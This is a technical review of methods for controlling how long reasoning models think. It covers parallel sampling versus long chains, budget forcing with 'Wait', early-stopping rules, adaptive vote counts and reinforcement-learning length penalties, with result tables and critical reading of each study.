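Ma and colleagues found that with two or more samples, skipping the thinking gave better coverage for the same number of tokens. But picking out the correct answer requires a reliable check. In theorem proving, where a program can verify formal proofs, many short attempts in parallel outperformed ordinary thinking with a quarter of the tokens and a seventh of the waiting time. For tasks with no checker, they chose the answer in which the model was most confident. That worked on some tasks, including a set of olympiad mathematics problems, where parallel short answers were more accurate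 than thinking and took a ninth of the time.

Other work suggests that skipping the thinking is safest on easy questions. *AdaptThink* (2025) reports that on MATH500, thinking brought notable benefits only on the challenging problems. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that models told to skip the thinking sometimes reason at length anyway.

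Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, made a more direct comparison of the two ways of using tokens. They gave a model about 16,000 thinking tokens, to use either on one chain or on several independent chains followed by a vote. The vote was up to 22% more accurate. However, the researchers had lengthened the single chain artificially, by inserting the word "Wait" whenever the model tried to stop. Their result is good evidence against extending a chain beyond its natural end, but much weaker evidence about the long chains that a model produces unprompted on hard problems.

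### Taking the chain that finishes first

Another option is to let the model think normally several times and prefer the shortest attempt. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) drew 20 answers per question from four open reasoning models. The table shows average results on three 30-problem mathematics contests, with average thinking tokens in brackets.

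| Model | Shortest of 20 | Random choice | Longest of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B | 63.4% (7,083) | 47.7% (12,270) | 28.9% (19,098) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 60.0% (5,791) | 55.5% (11,218) | 37.8% (19,233) |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% (10,109) | 68.9% (14,685) | 56.7% (21,867) |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 83.3% (12,750) | 78.2% (18,954) | 58.9% (24,615) |

All three columns use the same questions, so difficulty can't explain the differences. The length limit can't explain them either, because the researchers left out chains that hit it before the thinking ended. But the gain over a random choice varies a good deal. For DeepSeek-R1-0528, it comes almost entirely from one contest, where the shortest chains scored 83% and random ones 68%.

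The table counts only the tokens in the chosen chain. Finding the shortest of 20 chains means running all 20 until the first one finishes. For QwQ-32B, that takes roughly 20 × 10,109, or 200,000 tokens, against about 15,000 for a single ordinary answer. The table therefore shows that someone who is already drawing several chains should favor the ones that finish early, but not that short chains are a low-compute replacement for one long chain.

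Hassid and colleagues built a method on this. It starts k chains in parallel, stops them all once m have finished thinking, and takes a majority vote among those m, with ties going to the shortest chain. At run time it only has to detect which chains have finished. With m = 1, the method beat an ordinary majority vote at low token budgets, but for three of the four models the ordinary vote overtook it at higher ones, from about 45,000 to 100,000 tokens per question. With m = 3, it beat the ordinary vote at every budget, by about two points for QwQ-32B at 80,000 tokens and about four for DeepSeek-R1-0528 at 100,000. It was also up to a third faster, because it didn't wait for the slowest chain.

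These results don't show that a long chain would have succeeded if it had been cut short. Wang and colleagues found that long attempts usually go wrong near the start, so finishing early may only be a sign that an attempt avoided such a mistake. In Hassid and colleagues' data, correct chains also contained fewer words such as "wait", "but" and "however", in most cases even among chains of similar length. Lee and colleagues found hardly any such difference for their Nvidia model. The two studies counted different words on different models, so it is uncertain how well these words predict a wrong answer.

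### Where long chains win

Harder questions still took longer chains of thought to solve. When Hassid and colleagues split the contest questions into thirds by success rate, QwQ-32B's correct answers used an average of 8,400 thinking tokens in the easiest third, 14,800 in the middle third and 19,100 in the hardest. Within each third, correct answers had shorter chains than wrong ones. But on the hardest third of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the chains for correct answers were as long as those for wrong ones or slightly longer.

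The date questions in *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* allow a rough comparison of sampling and long reasoning at equal output length. On the hardest level, thinking raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 9% to 45% and took about ten times as many words, so ten direct answers would use about as many words as one long one. If every question had the same 9% chance, those ten would include a right answer about 60% of the time, so sampling might do better than thinking if a perfect checker picked the answer. Voting would work only if the wrong answers were widely scattered. But the 9% probably comes from a minority of questions that the model can answer without thinking, in which case ten samples would add much less.

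Hariri and colleagues' 2026 data extend this to newer models. They ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b at three effort settings, which users choose to tell the model how much to think. At each setting, they drew 80 responses to each of 186 contest problems from 2025 and 2026. They also had another model, Qwen3.6, pick the best response without seeing the answer key.

| Effort setting | At least one of 80 responses right | Response chosen by Qwen3.6 right |
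|---|---|---|
| Low | 72.6% | 58.1% |
| Medium | 91.9% | 75.8% |
| High | 93.6% | 81.7% |

Even a perfect checker choosing among the low-effort responses would have solved fewer problems than Qwen3.6 did by choosing imperfectly among the medium-effort ones. On roughly a fifth of the problems, none of the 80 short attempts produced a correct answer, but longer attempts did. The comparison does not control for the number of tokens used. High effort evidently used far more tokens, since 16% of its responses hit the cap of 81,920 tokens and no low-effort response did. More low-effort samples would have closed some of the gap. Medium and high effort differ little in coverage, so medium effort may well be the better use of tokens when a checker is available.

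The comparisons favor sampling when short attempts succeed fairly often and there is a way to tell which ones succeeded. A long chain works better when a short attempt has almost no chance of success, or when the user needs one answer and there is no way to check it. The direct comparisons at equal token budgets come from 2025 and mostly use models of the DeepSeek-R1 generation, so the budgets at which one approach overtakes the other are probably different for current models.

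### Budget forcing

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues introduced the insertion of "Wait" in *s1* (January 2025). They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 difficult questions with reasoning generated by a Google model, then controlled the length of its chains of thought with a method they called *budget forcing*. To shorten a chain, the software inserts the token that ends the thinking stage, optionally followed by "Final Answer:", and the model gives the best answer it has. To lengthen one, the software blocks that token and adds "Wait" instead. In the paper's example, the model first counts two r's in "raspberry", then counts again after the added "Wait" and finds three.

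The software needs only a token counter and a way to set the next token. The method's clearest advantage is control over the length of the reasoning. When Muennighoff and colleagues instead stated a token limit in the prompt, the model kept to it in only two of five test runs, because it couldn't reliably count its tokens. When they stated a limit in steps, the model used fewer steps but made each one longer.

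On AIME 2024, the model solved 15 of 30 problems (50%) when it stopped by itself and 17 (57%) with budget forcing, giving one answer per problem. In a separate comparison, the researchers blocked the end of thinking twice. The model solved one more problem when they added "Wait" each time than when they didn't intervene, but no more when they added "Hmm", "Alternatively" or nothing. On MATH500, "Wait" made no difference. The two-problem gain on AIME could easily be luck, because when the researchers compared two versions of their training data on that test, a one-problem difference had a 95% confidence interval from 13 points worse to 20 points better.

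Accuracy stopped improving by the time the software had blocked six of the model's attempts to end its reasoning, and blocking too many sent the model into repetitive loops.

Ghosal and colleagues repeated the procedure with three smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024. In every case, accuracy rose and then fell as thinking got longer. In one example, it rose from 82.2% at 385 tokens to 87.3% at 1,100, then fell to 70.3% at almost 16,000. The curves include chains that were capped below their natural length, so some of the initial rise may come from lifting the cap rather than from adding "Wait". The later fall is much larger than the two-problem gain in *s1*.

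They explain the rise and fall by the spread of the model's answers. In their simplified picture, answers lie on a line and follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma_\pi$. The reward is another bell curve, with standard deviation $\sigma_r$, and its center lies a distance d from the center of the answers. The expected reward is then

$$\frac{1}{s\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-d^2/(2s^2)}, \qquad s^2 = \sigma_r^2+\sigma_\pi^2$$

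If the typical answer is far from the rewarded one, more spread helps at first because some answers now fall close to the rewarded one. The expected reward peaks when s equals d, and further spread lowers it. With d = 3 and $\sigma_r = 1$, for example, the best $\sigma_\pi$ is about 2.8. To test the idea, Ghosal and colleagues sampled several answers after each "Wait" from the smallest model and found that the answers became more scattered.

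Their conclusion from this, that the early gain is an illusion, is too strong. On a test with right and wrong answers, expected reward is the chance of being right, so a model with a higher expected reward is right more often, whatever the reason. Their account does raise a fair question about whether adding "Wait" is worthwhile. If it helps mainly by making the model abandon a wrong answer, a fresh sample should do the same, without the growing risk of making it abandon a right one.

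Muennighoff and colleagues argued that extending one chain works better than sampling in parallel, because a vote among 64 answers from the original Qwen model was still less accurate than their fine-tuned model. But the fine-tuning had changed the model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how the tokens were used. Another of their experiments is evidence against their claim. They redrew answers from the fine-tuned model until one came in under a length limit, and accuracy was higher with tighter limits. Hassid and colleagues' results show the same pattern, and exploiting it here likewise takes a lot of computation. Getting an answer under 3,500 tokens took an average of 655 attempts.

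### Probing where a chain could have stopped

Budget forcing can end a chain at any point but gives no guidance about where. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (Guan, Li and colleagues, October 2026) measured how much a well-chosen stopping point could save. Its method, *step-wise truncation probing*, divides a finished chain into steps of about 256 tokens. At the start and after each step, the model answers 16 times from the reasoning up to that point, which gives an accuracy for each stopping point on the same chain.

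Write $L(k)$ for the number of thinking tokens in the first k of n steps, and $P(k)$ for the share of the 16 answers that are right. Let $k^*$ be the earliest place where $P$ reaches its highest value. Two measures follow:

$$\text{overthinking ratio} = 1-\frac{L(k^*)}{L(n)}, \qquad \text{accuracy degradation} = P(k^*)-P(n)$$

Suppose a chain has four steps of equal length, and the number of correct answers out of 16 is 2 before the first step, then 9, 14, 14 and 12 after the successive steps. Accuracy first peaks after the second step, so the overthinking ratio is 50%. The number of correct answers falls from 14 at the peak to 12 at the end, so accuracy degradation is 2/16, or 12.5 percentage points. Outcome efficiency is instead based on where the first correct answer appears in the model's own text, regardless of whether the model would give that answer reliably.

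Guan and colleagues applied this to six open models and 963 questions in mathematics, science and programming, with 16 chains per question. On average, 64% of thinking tokens came after the peak, and accuracy fell by 9 points between the peak and the end. The share of tokens after the peak was highest on MATH500, at 79%, but accuracy there fell by less than 2 points. On GPQA the share was 61%, and accuracy fell by 17 points. Wasted tokens and lost accuracy are thus largely separate problems, as the earlier measurements on easy questions also suggested.

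The 9-point figure overstates the harm because the peak is the highest of many noisy measurements. Suppose a chain's true accuracy is 50% at all 30 stopping places. With 16 answers at each place, measured accuracy would vary by about 12 points either way, and the highest measurement would typically be around 75%. Accuracy degradation would then be about 25 points, even though true accuracy never fell. This effect is strongest where the model's answers vary most and weakest where they are nearly always right, so it could explain some of the difference between GPQA and MATH500.

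### Accuracy-cost frontiers for stopping rules

Guan and colleagues used the same measurements to compare three kinds of stopping rule. *Routing* chooses before the model starts whether it should think in full or not at all. A *fixed budget* sets a token cap for each question in advance. *Early exit* monitors the chain as the model writes it and ends it when some signal appears. For each kind of rule, they computed the highest average accuracy that perfect choices could reach using at most B tokens on average. The rule's *frontier* is the curve of these accuracies plotted against B.

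Full thinking scored 72.3% in these measurements. The frontiers compare with it as follows:

| Kind of rule | What perfect choices would require | Share of full-thinking tokens needed to reach 72.3% | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Accuracy on the question with and without thinking | 71% | about 73% |
| Fixed budget | Accuracy on the question at every possible cap | 35% | about 76% |
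| Early exit | Accuracy at every point of the particular chain | 14% | about 81% |

The order of the rows follows from the definitions. A cap of zero or a very large cap reproduces either routing choice, and stopping each chain separately can reproduce any cap, so a more flexible rule can never have a lower frontier. The definitions don't determine the sizes of the gaps, which are the main finding. Even perfect routing would save less than a third of the tokens, which suggests that most of the surplus tokens are in chains the model needs to start.

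Nobody could deploy these perfect rules, because they use the answer key. The noise problem also affects the early-exit ceiling, which is essentially the average of the measured peaks. Guan and colleagues therefore tested one published method of each kind, adapted to their data. ThinkSwitcher predicts from the question whether long reasoning will help. Predictive Scheduling predicts the chance of success at different budgets and uses this to set a cap. Both need a predictor trained beforehand, but nothing from the chain itself. ThinkBrake needs the model's next-token probabilities at permitted stopping places. The operator of an open model can read these, but the user of a commercial service often can't.

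All three fell below their frontiers. Their token counts also exclude the compute needed to calculate the signals, so the practical savings would be somewhat smaller. The simpler rule of stopping after two confirmations requires only a way to spot answers in the text, but it helped one Qwen3 model and hurt another.

### Searching for a shorter chain

Every early-exit rule is limited to the chain that the model happens to be writing. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, looked for better chains elsewhere among those the model could write. Their method, SAGE, keeps a small number m of partial chains. In each round it samples 2m possible next steps for each of them, and retains the m best extensions. The score of a partial chain is the average log-probability of its tokens,

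$$\Phi(y_{\le k}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x)$$

where x is the question, $y_i$ is the i-th token, and $\pi_\theta$ gives the model's probability for it. The search finishes when it has as many completed chains as the user asked for. At run time it needs these probabilities at every step and the ability to branch, but no answer key and no second model.

An earlier version of the search branched at every token. On 100 MATH-500 problems, ordinary sampling from a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 84% with 3,419 tokens per answer, while the search with four partial chains scored 92% with 2,609. When Huang and colleagues ranked partial chains by the probability of the latest token alone, answers shortened further to 2,129 tokens, but accuracy fell to 79%. When they ranked by the whole chain, the token that ends the thinking tended to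 rank first as soon as it appeared among the candidates.

They conclude that reasoning models implicitly know when to stop, and that ordinary sampling hides this. Their experiments support the narrower claim that the model can often write a shorter correct chain than the one sampling produces. The chains are shorter partly because the search grows all the partial chains together and returns the first to finish, much as Hassid and colleagues' method does. The failure of the latest-token version shows that the score matters too. But a high average probability isn't a reliable sign of a good answer. When Hariri and colleagues used it to choose among 80 completed responses from Qwen3-30B, accuracy fell from 75.6% to 65.8%. It seems to work better for steering a chain as it grows than for judging finished ones.

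SAGE returns a shorter chain of thought, but its search with two partial chains generates several times as many tokens as that chain contains, because each round samples eight steps and keeps only two. This makes SAGE more useful for generating training examples than for answering users.

Huang and colleagues' training variant, SAGE-RL, uses it in that way. In ordinary reinforcement learning they drew eight rollouts per question. In SAGE-RL, two of the eight came from the search and six from normal sampling, and nothing else changed. After training, the model answers by ordinary sampling, with no search. The table gives accuracy and average length in tokens:

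| Model and test | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with SAGE rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, MATH-500 | 83.2%, 4,882 | 83.6%, 3,907 | 84.8%, 2,915 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, AIME 2025 | 20.9%, 11,669 | 24.1%, 8,263 | 26.5%, 7,479 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 91.6%, 3,871 | 92.0%, 3,219 | 93.0%, 2,141 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME 2025 | 37.1%, 12,540 | 38.4%, 10,123 | 38.0%, 6,583 |
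| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 94.4%, 5,640 | 93.6%, 4,470 | 95.0%, 3,015 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 67.3%, 18,342 | 66.6%, 13,981 | 66.6%, 10,052 |

Ordinary GRPO shortened the answers of all three models, which fits the pattern that models already trained to reason at length become briefer with further training on correctness. Using SAGE rollouts shortened them by a further 10% to 35% in these rows, at similar or better accuracy, but increased the training time for the 1.5-billion-parameter model from 27.1 to 30.2 hours. The token savings are more dependable than the accuracy gains. Qwen3-8B lost a little accuracy on AIME 2025 and on a set of olympiad problems, although the paper claims comprehensive improvements in reasoning ability.

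Drawing several chains and keeping the shortest takes less compute than SAGE as a way to find short examples. Hassid and colleagues did this with ten QwQ-32B chains for each of the 1,000 questions from *s1*, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the results. The model averaged 57.9% on the three contests and used 6% fewer thinking tokens than one trained on randomly chosen chains, which averaged 56.3%. The effect is smaller than in the SAGE experiment, which may be because SAGE finds better examples or because reinforcement learning makes better use of them, since the two experiments differ in both respects.

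### Deciding when to stop drawing samples

Sampling also wastes compute when an operator draws the same number of answers to every question. If 32 votes are worthwhile on the hardest questions, most of them are wasted on a question where the first five samples agree. *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking* (2026) calls this overscaling. It argues that overscaling differs from overthinking, which arises within a single question, because a system-wide sample count makes the compute spent on one question depend on the needs of others.

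Two established methods decide during sampling how many answers to draw. Adaptive self-consistency draws one sample at a time and stops when the leading answer is very likely to stay ahead. Early-stopping self-consistency draws small batches and stops when all the answers in a batch agree. *Small RL Controller, Large Language Model* (Dai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) replaces these hand-written rules with a small neural network trained by reinforcement learning. After each round, the network receives the counts of the five most common answers, the number of samples so far, and the entropy of the counts, which measures how scattered the answers are. It then stops or requests one, two or four more samples.

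During training, each extra round and each extra sample carries a small penalty. When the network stops, it earns +1 if the current vote matches the result that 32 samples would have given, and −1 otherwise. It therefore learns to recognize when a vote has settled, whether or not the answer is correct. This is a sensible target because further samples would not correct a settled vote for a wrong answer. Training also needs no answer key. Dai and colleagues used only 200 questions.

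These are their average results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on three mathematics contests:

| Rule | Accuracy | Samples per question | Rounds, one after another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed vote of 32 | 54.8% | 32 | 1 |
| Adaptive self-consistency | 54.8% | 15.3 | 15.3 |
| Early-stopping self-consistency | 54.4% | 20.3 | 4.1 |
| Learned controller | 54.6% | 10.9 | 2.8 |

The controller kept nearly all the accuracy of the fixed vote with a third of the samples. A weaker model with 0.6 billion parameters needed about 20 samples because its answers agreed less often. A fixed vote can still be faster with enough hardware, since all 32 samples run at once.

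Because the controller uses only final answers, it also works with commercial models whose reasoning and token probabilities are hidden. Dai and colleagues tested it on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano, where it used about 17 samples per question. It requires answers that a program can compare, and it doesn't affect the reasoning within each sample. On an easy question it can stop after a few chains, but each chain will still be as long as the model learned to make it.

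## Training models to keep to a budget

Sampling and stopping rules don't change the model, so developers who want shorter chains of thought by default have to train for them, usually by making length affect the reward in reinforcement learning. They can add a *length penalty*, a term in the reward that lowers the score of longer rollouts, or set a *thinking budget*, a limit or target in tokens for the chain of thought. Small details of the formula determine whether the model learns to solve problems with less reasoning or to stop before solving them.

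### What a simple penalty rewards

The most obvious penalty charges a fixed price per token. Write R for the correctness reward (1 or 0), ℓ for the length in thousands of tokens, and λ for the price per thousand:

$$\text{score} = R - \lambda\,\ell$$

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, minus a penalty of λ per thousand tokens. A model attempts a hard question twice, once correctly in 8,000 tokens and once wrongly in 500. The correct answer scores 1 − 8λ and the wrong one −0.5λ, so the wrong one scores higher once λ exceeds about 0.133. At λ = 0.2, the scores are −0.6 and −0.1, and training pushes the model towards the short wrong answer.

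A smaller λ fixes this pair but not the questions on which every rollout fails. On those questions, the rollouts' rewards differ only in the length penalty, and GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels λ. Two wrong rollouts of 500 and 8,000 tokens get advantages of +1 and −1 whether λ is 0.2 or 0.0002. Training therefore rewards the model for stopping early on the questions where it may most need to reason for longer.

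Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, derive the general case. If S is any length score added to the reward with weight λ, the advantage is

$$A = \frac{R-\bar R+\lambda\,(S-\bar S)}{\text{std}(R+\lambda S)}$$

where a bar marks the group's average and std is the standard deviation within the group. When all rewards are equal, this reduces to $(S-\bar S)/\text{std}(S)$, and λ has disappeared.

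Their alternative, GR3 (Group Relative Reward Rescaling, March 2026), multiplies the reward by a length factor instead:

$$\text{score} = R\cdot\frac{1}{1+\alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell}$$

Here $\bar\ell$ is the average length of the group's rollouts and α sets the strength. The table shows both formulas applied to a group of three rollouts, with the α that Li and colleagues used for mathematics.

| Rollout | Subtracting, λ = 0.05 | Subtracting, λ = 0.2 | Multiplying, α = 0.33 |
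|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 8,000 tokens | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0.57 |
| Right, 2,000 tokens | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Wrong, 500 tokens | −0.025 | −0.10 | 0 |

With multiplication, a wrong answer scores zero at any length, so no value of α can rank it above a right one. If every answer in a group is wrong, they all score zero and the group gives no signal about length. When Li and colleagues trained with subtraction at several values of λ, answers shortened quickly in every run and the task reward fell, whereas with multiplication it kept improving.

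Multiplying doesn't help when every rollout is right. Two right answers of 500 and 8,000 tokens get advantages of +1 and −1 for any α, so training discourages the long right answer as strongly as it would a wrong one. Li and colleagues prove that no choice of α avoids this, and they drop such groups from training. For the other groups, they use a short trial run to pick the largest α at which a top-scoring answer of average length almost always keeps a non-negative advantage.

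Dropping those groups removes any direct pressure to be brief on the questions the model always gets right, which have the most waste. Any shortening there has to carry over from training on harder questions. This evidently happens, because GR3 cut a 7-billion-parameter model's answers on MATH500 from 3,994 tokens to 1,764. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes another fix, DRPO, which weights right answers by length but normalizes the weights only among right answers, so the learning signal for a right answer stays positive however long it is.

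### Penalties relative to other rollouts

A fixed price per token treats 2 + 3 and an olympiad problem alike. Many developers therefore compare each rollout with others on the same question. Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in January 2025, used an early version. As Li and colleagues give the formula, it adds λS to the correctness reward, with

$$S = \begin{cases} 0.5-\dfrac{\ell-\ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max}-\ell_{\min}} & \text{if right}\\[2ex] \min\!\left(0.5-\dfrac{\ell-\ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max}-\ell_{\min}},\,0\right) & \text{if wrong}\end{cases}$$

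The shortest rollout in the group gains 0.5λ if it is right, and the longest loses 0.5λ. The formula can penalize a wrong rollout but never gives it a bonus. Right answers outscore wrong ones as long as λ is below 2, which avoids the inversion in the 8,000-token example. The formula still favors shorter answers on questions where every rollout fails.

Three groups trained models with this kind of penalty to compare with their own methods, and got very different results. Li and colleagues' training collapsed, and they left the results out. In *ThinkPrune*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the penalty cut the average answer length of a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model by 60%, with almost no change in average accuracy. When Wei and colleagues tried it on three Qwen3 models, thinking got only 2% to 6% shorter, no better than ordinary GRPO overall. Settings such as the weight λ,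 the starting model, the questions and the number of training steps evidently matter at least as much as the formula, so one paper's ranking of penalties is weak evidence of which works best.

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, penalize only correct answers:

$$\text{score} = \mathbf{1}\{\text{right}\}\cdot\left(1-\alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\ell-m}{s}\right)\right)$$

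The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of the correct answers to that question. With α = 0.2, a correct answer scores 0.90 if its length is average, about 0.95 if it is one standard deviation shorter, and about 0.85 if it is one standard deviation longer. No correct answer scores below 0.8.

Two distilled models were trained on 3,200 mathematics problems for only 100 steps. With a penalty of α = 0.1, the 7-billion-parameter model's answers on MATH500 shrank from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and accuracy fell by about one point. With α = 0.2, its answers on AIME 2024 shrank from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000, and accuracy fell by about two points. Compared with the same training at α = 0, α = 0.2 saved 77% of tokens on GSM8K and 22% on AIME, so the penalty shortened answers to easy questions the most. At α =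 0.4, answers shortened so fast that accuracy dropped noticeably.

Arora and Zanette had already run into the problem with dividing by the standard deviation. If all the answers to a question are right and their scores are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1, the shortest answer's advantage after the division is

$$\frac{\alpha/2}{\alpha/\sqrt{12}} = \sqrt3$$

for every α. When they trained with this division, length fell rapidly and took accuracy with it, so their method leaves it out.

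*Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* lists several safeguards that other developers have added. Short-RL turns off its penalty when accuracy in a batch drops. Light-R1 limits the reward for shortening to prevent what its developers call "length collapse". AutoThink rewards wrong answers for being longer. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) aims for short answers to simple questions but puts accuracy first on hard ones.

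### Hard limits

ThinkPrune puts no price on tokens below a limit. Its reward for an answer Y with limit L is

$$R = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the first } L \text{ tokens of } Y \text{ contain a correct final answer}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With a token limit L of 2,000, correct answers of 100 and 1,900 tokens earn the same reward, and a correct answer at token 2,001 earns none. If L starts far below the model's usual length, few rollouts earn any reward, so Hou and colleagues lower it in rounds, from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000. After each round, they consider the versions whose accuracy on older AIME problems is within 10% of the original model's and keep the one with the shortest answers. The prompt also states the limit.

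They applied this to three models. The averages cover four mathematics tests.

| Model | Average accuracy | Average tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 56.8% → 57.4% | 10,355 → 3,574 | 29.4% → 27.1% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 65.7% → 63.2% | 5,914 → 3,370 | 40.3% → 36.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 85.6% → 82.4% | 8,763 → 4,494 | 78.8% → 72.5% |

Only the first model shortened its answers without losing average accuracy. It had learned to reason purely by imitation, whereas the other two had already been trained with reinforcement learning. (DeepScaleR is the first model after such training.) Reinforcement learning on mathematics usually improves a model that has never had any, and this improvement probably offset the accuracy lost to the limit. The other two models had less left to gain, so their average accuracy fell.

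A model trained with a cap of 2,000 tokens can still exceed it at test time. The distilled model averaged 5,631 tokens on AIME when allowed 32,768. Hou and colleagues interpret this as evidence that pruning leaves deep reasoning intact, but QwQ-32B's six-point drop on AIME suggests some damage. Its AIME answers could be shortened from about 14,000 tokens to 8,000 with little loss of accuracy, but shortening them further reduced accuracy sharply.

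DAPO, one of the newer training methods that Tang and colleagues compared, applies its length penalty gradually. The penalty is zero until a rollout comes within a set distance of the length cap, then grows steadily to −1 at the cap.

### Limits and penalties on the same model

Li and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model with several of these rewards and compared the results after 800 steps. The first row gives the model's scores before training.

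| Training | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 16,531 | 83.9% | 5,399 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 41.0% | 12,885 | 87.2% | 5,788 |
| Cap of 4,000 tokens | 32.5% | 3,419 | 86.5% | 1,438 |
| Cap of 8,000 tokens | 34.8% | 6,684 | 87.6% | 2,918 |
| Arora and Zanette's penalty, weight 0.01 | 41.4% | 9,544 | 76.0% | 1,349 |
| Arora and Zanette's penalty, weight 0.2 | 41.3% | 10,412 | 60.5% | 1,265 |
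| GR3 | 44.0% | 8,760 | 88.7% | 2,405 |

The model trained with the 4,000-token cap scores higher than the untrained model on both tests and uses about a quarter of the tokens. However, its gain on AIME is 8.5 points smaller than the 11-point gain from ordinary GRPO, a shortfall that a comparison with the untrained model alone would not show.

Arora and Zanette's penalty sharply reduced accuracy on the easier test but left accuracy on AIME unchanged. Li and colleagues attribute this to dividing by the standard deviation of the lengths. If the correct answers to an easy question differ by about 10 tokens, then 10 extra tokens change the penalty as much as 2,000 extra tokens do on a hard question where lengths differ by 2,000. The pressure to be brief is therefore extreme on easy questions. Asked to rotate the complex number 7 + 2i by 90° around the origin, one model trained this way wrote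 a single garbled line and answered −2i instead of −2 + 7i.

This explanation is plausible, but the 60.5% is hard to reconcile with Arora and Zanette's own results, in which MATH500 accuracy fell by about a point. Li and colleagues trained for eight times as many steps. They also say that all their experiments used the standard GRPO advantage, which includes the division that Arora and Zanette warn against. The 60.5% therefore probably comes from that version of the penalty. The token counts are consistent with this, since raising the weight twentyfold hardly changed the length of the answers.

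GR3 beat even ordinary GRPO on both tests. Li and colleagues suggest that long rollouts spread the learning signal over many unimportant tokens, and that shorter ones concentrate it. GR3 also beat GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter model, scoring 60.1% on AIME 2024 with 7,923 tokens, compared with GRPO's 57.1% with 11,079. However, GR3's inventors ran these tests themselves, and the comparison includes no results on GR3 from anyone else.

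### Telling the model its budget

The penalties described so far fix one trade-off for good. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, instead train a model to take its budget from the prompt. They add "Think for N tokens" to each training question, with N drawn at random between 100 and 4,000, and use the reward

$$r = \mathbf{1}\{\text{right}\} - \alpha\,|N-\ell|$$

with ℓ now in single tokens and α = 0.0003, so a miss of 1,000 tokens costs 0.3. This penalty is additive, and a right answer more than 3,333 tokens off target scores below a wrong answer that hits it. But since training capped rollouts at about 4,000 tokens, misses that large must have been rare. If every rollout fails, the reward pushes the model towards the requested length, not towards the shortest answer.

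The formula also rewards padding, which in effect trains a model to overthink when the prompt specifies more tokens than the question needs. For example, if the prompt specifies 3,600 tokens and the question needs 300, a correct 300-token answer scores only 0.01.

A second version, L1-Max, treats N as a maximum:

$$r = \mathbf{1}\{\text{right}\}\cdot\text{clip}\big(\alpha(N-\ell)+0.5,\ 0,\ 1\big)$$

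The clip function keeps the factor between 0 and 1. A right answer exactly on budget scores 0.5. If α is again 0.0003, the score rises to 1 for a right answer 1,667 tokens under budget and falls to 0 for one 1,667 tokens over. This reward multiplies correctness by a length factor, as Arora and Zanette's does and as GR3 did a year later. Li and colleagues show that penalizing length only in right answers is equivalent to multiplying when every reward is 0 or 1. GR3's multiplication is new mainly for graded rewards, such as a scoring model's rating of a chat response.

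Aggarwal and Welleck applied both versions to DeepScaleR-1.5B. They report that answer lengths missed the target by about 3% on mathematics, but they averaged the lengths of all the answers before comparing them with the target, so answers that were too long offset those that were too short. The root-mean-square error, in which misses can't cancel, was 18%, and further training reduced it to 10%. On general reasoning and knowledge questions, which the model had not trained on, even the average lengths were off by 20% to 40%.

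At 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1 was 20 to 25 points more accurate than the same model under budget forcing, which often cuts a long solution off midway. Training for exact lengths lowered accuracy by about one point compared with ordinary training in the same 4,000-token window, and L1-Max lost no accuracy. But the short window limited all of these models. Aggarwal and Welleck expect that L1 would need training with longer contexts to match the original DeepScaleR, which had a 24,000-token window.

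At least one large developer, the Korean company Naver, has adopted the method. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training the model for about 300 steps with the exact reward and then about 100 with the maximum reward, at budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

A model that knows its budget at the start can still lose track of how much it has used. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *BudgetThinker*, have the software insert a special token at each eighth of the budget B to show how much remains. They first fine-tune a model on examples that contain these markers, then apply reinforcement learning with

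$$R = 0.7\cdot\mathbf{1}\{\text{right}\}+0.15\cdot\mathbf{1}\{\text{format}\}+0.15\cdot\max\!\left(1-\gamma\left(\frac{B-\ell}{B}\right)^2,\,0\right)$$

where γ is 1 for answers under budget and 16 for answers over it. An overrun of 25% forfeits the whole length term. That term is worth at most 0.15, so a right answer in the proper format that badly overruns its budget still scores 0.85, against 0.30 for a perfectly timed wrong one. Keeping the length term small and bounded is another way to prevent the inversion.

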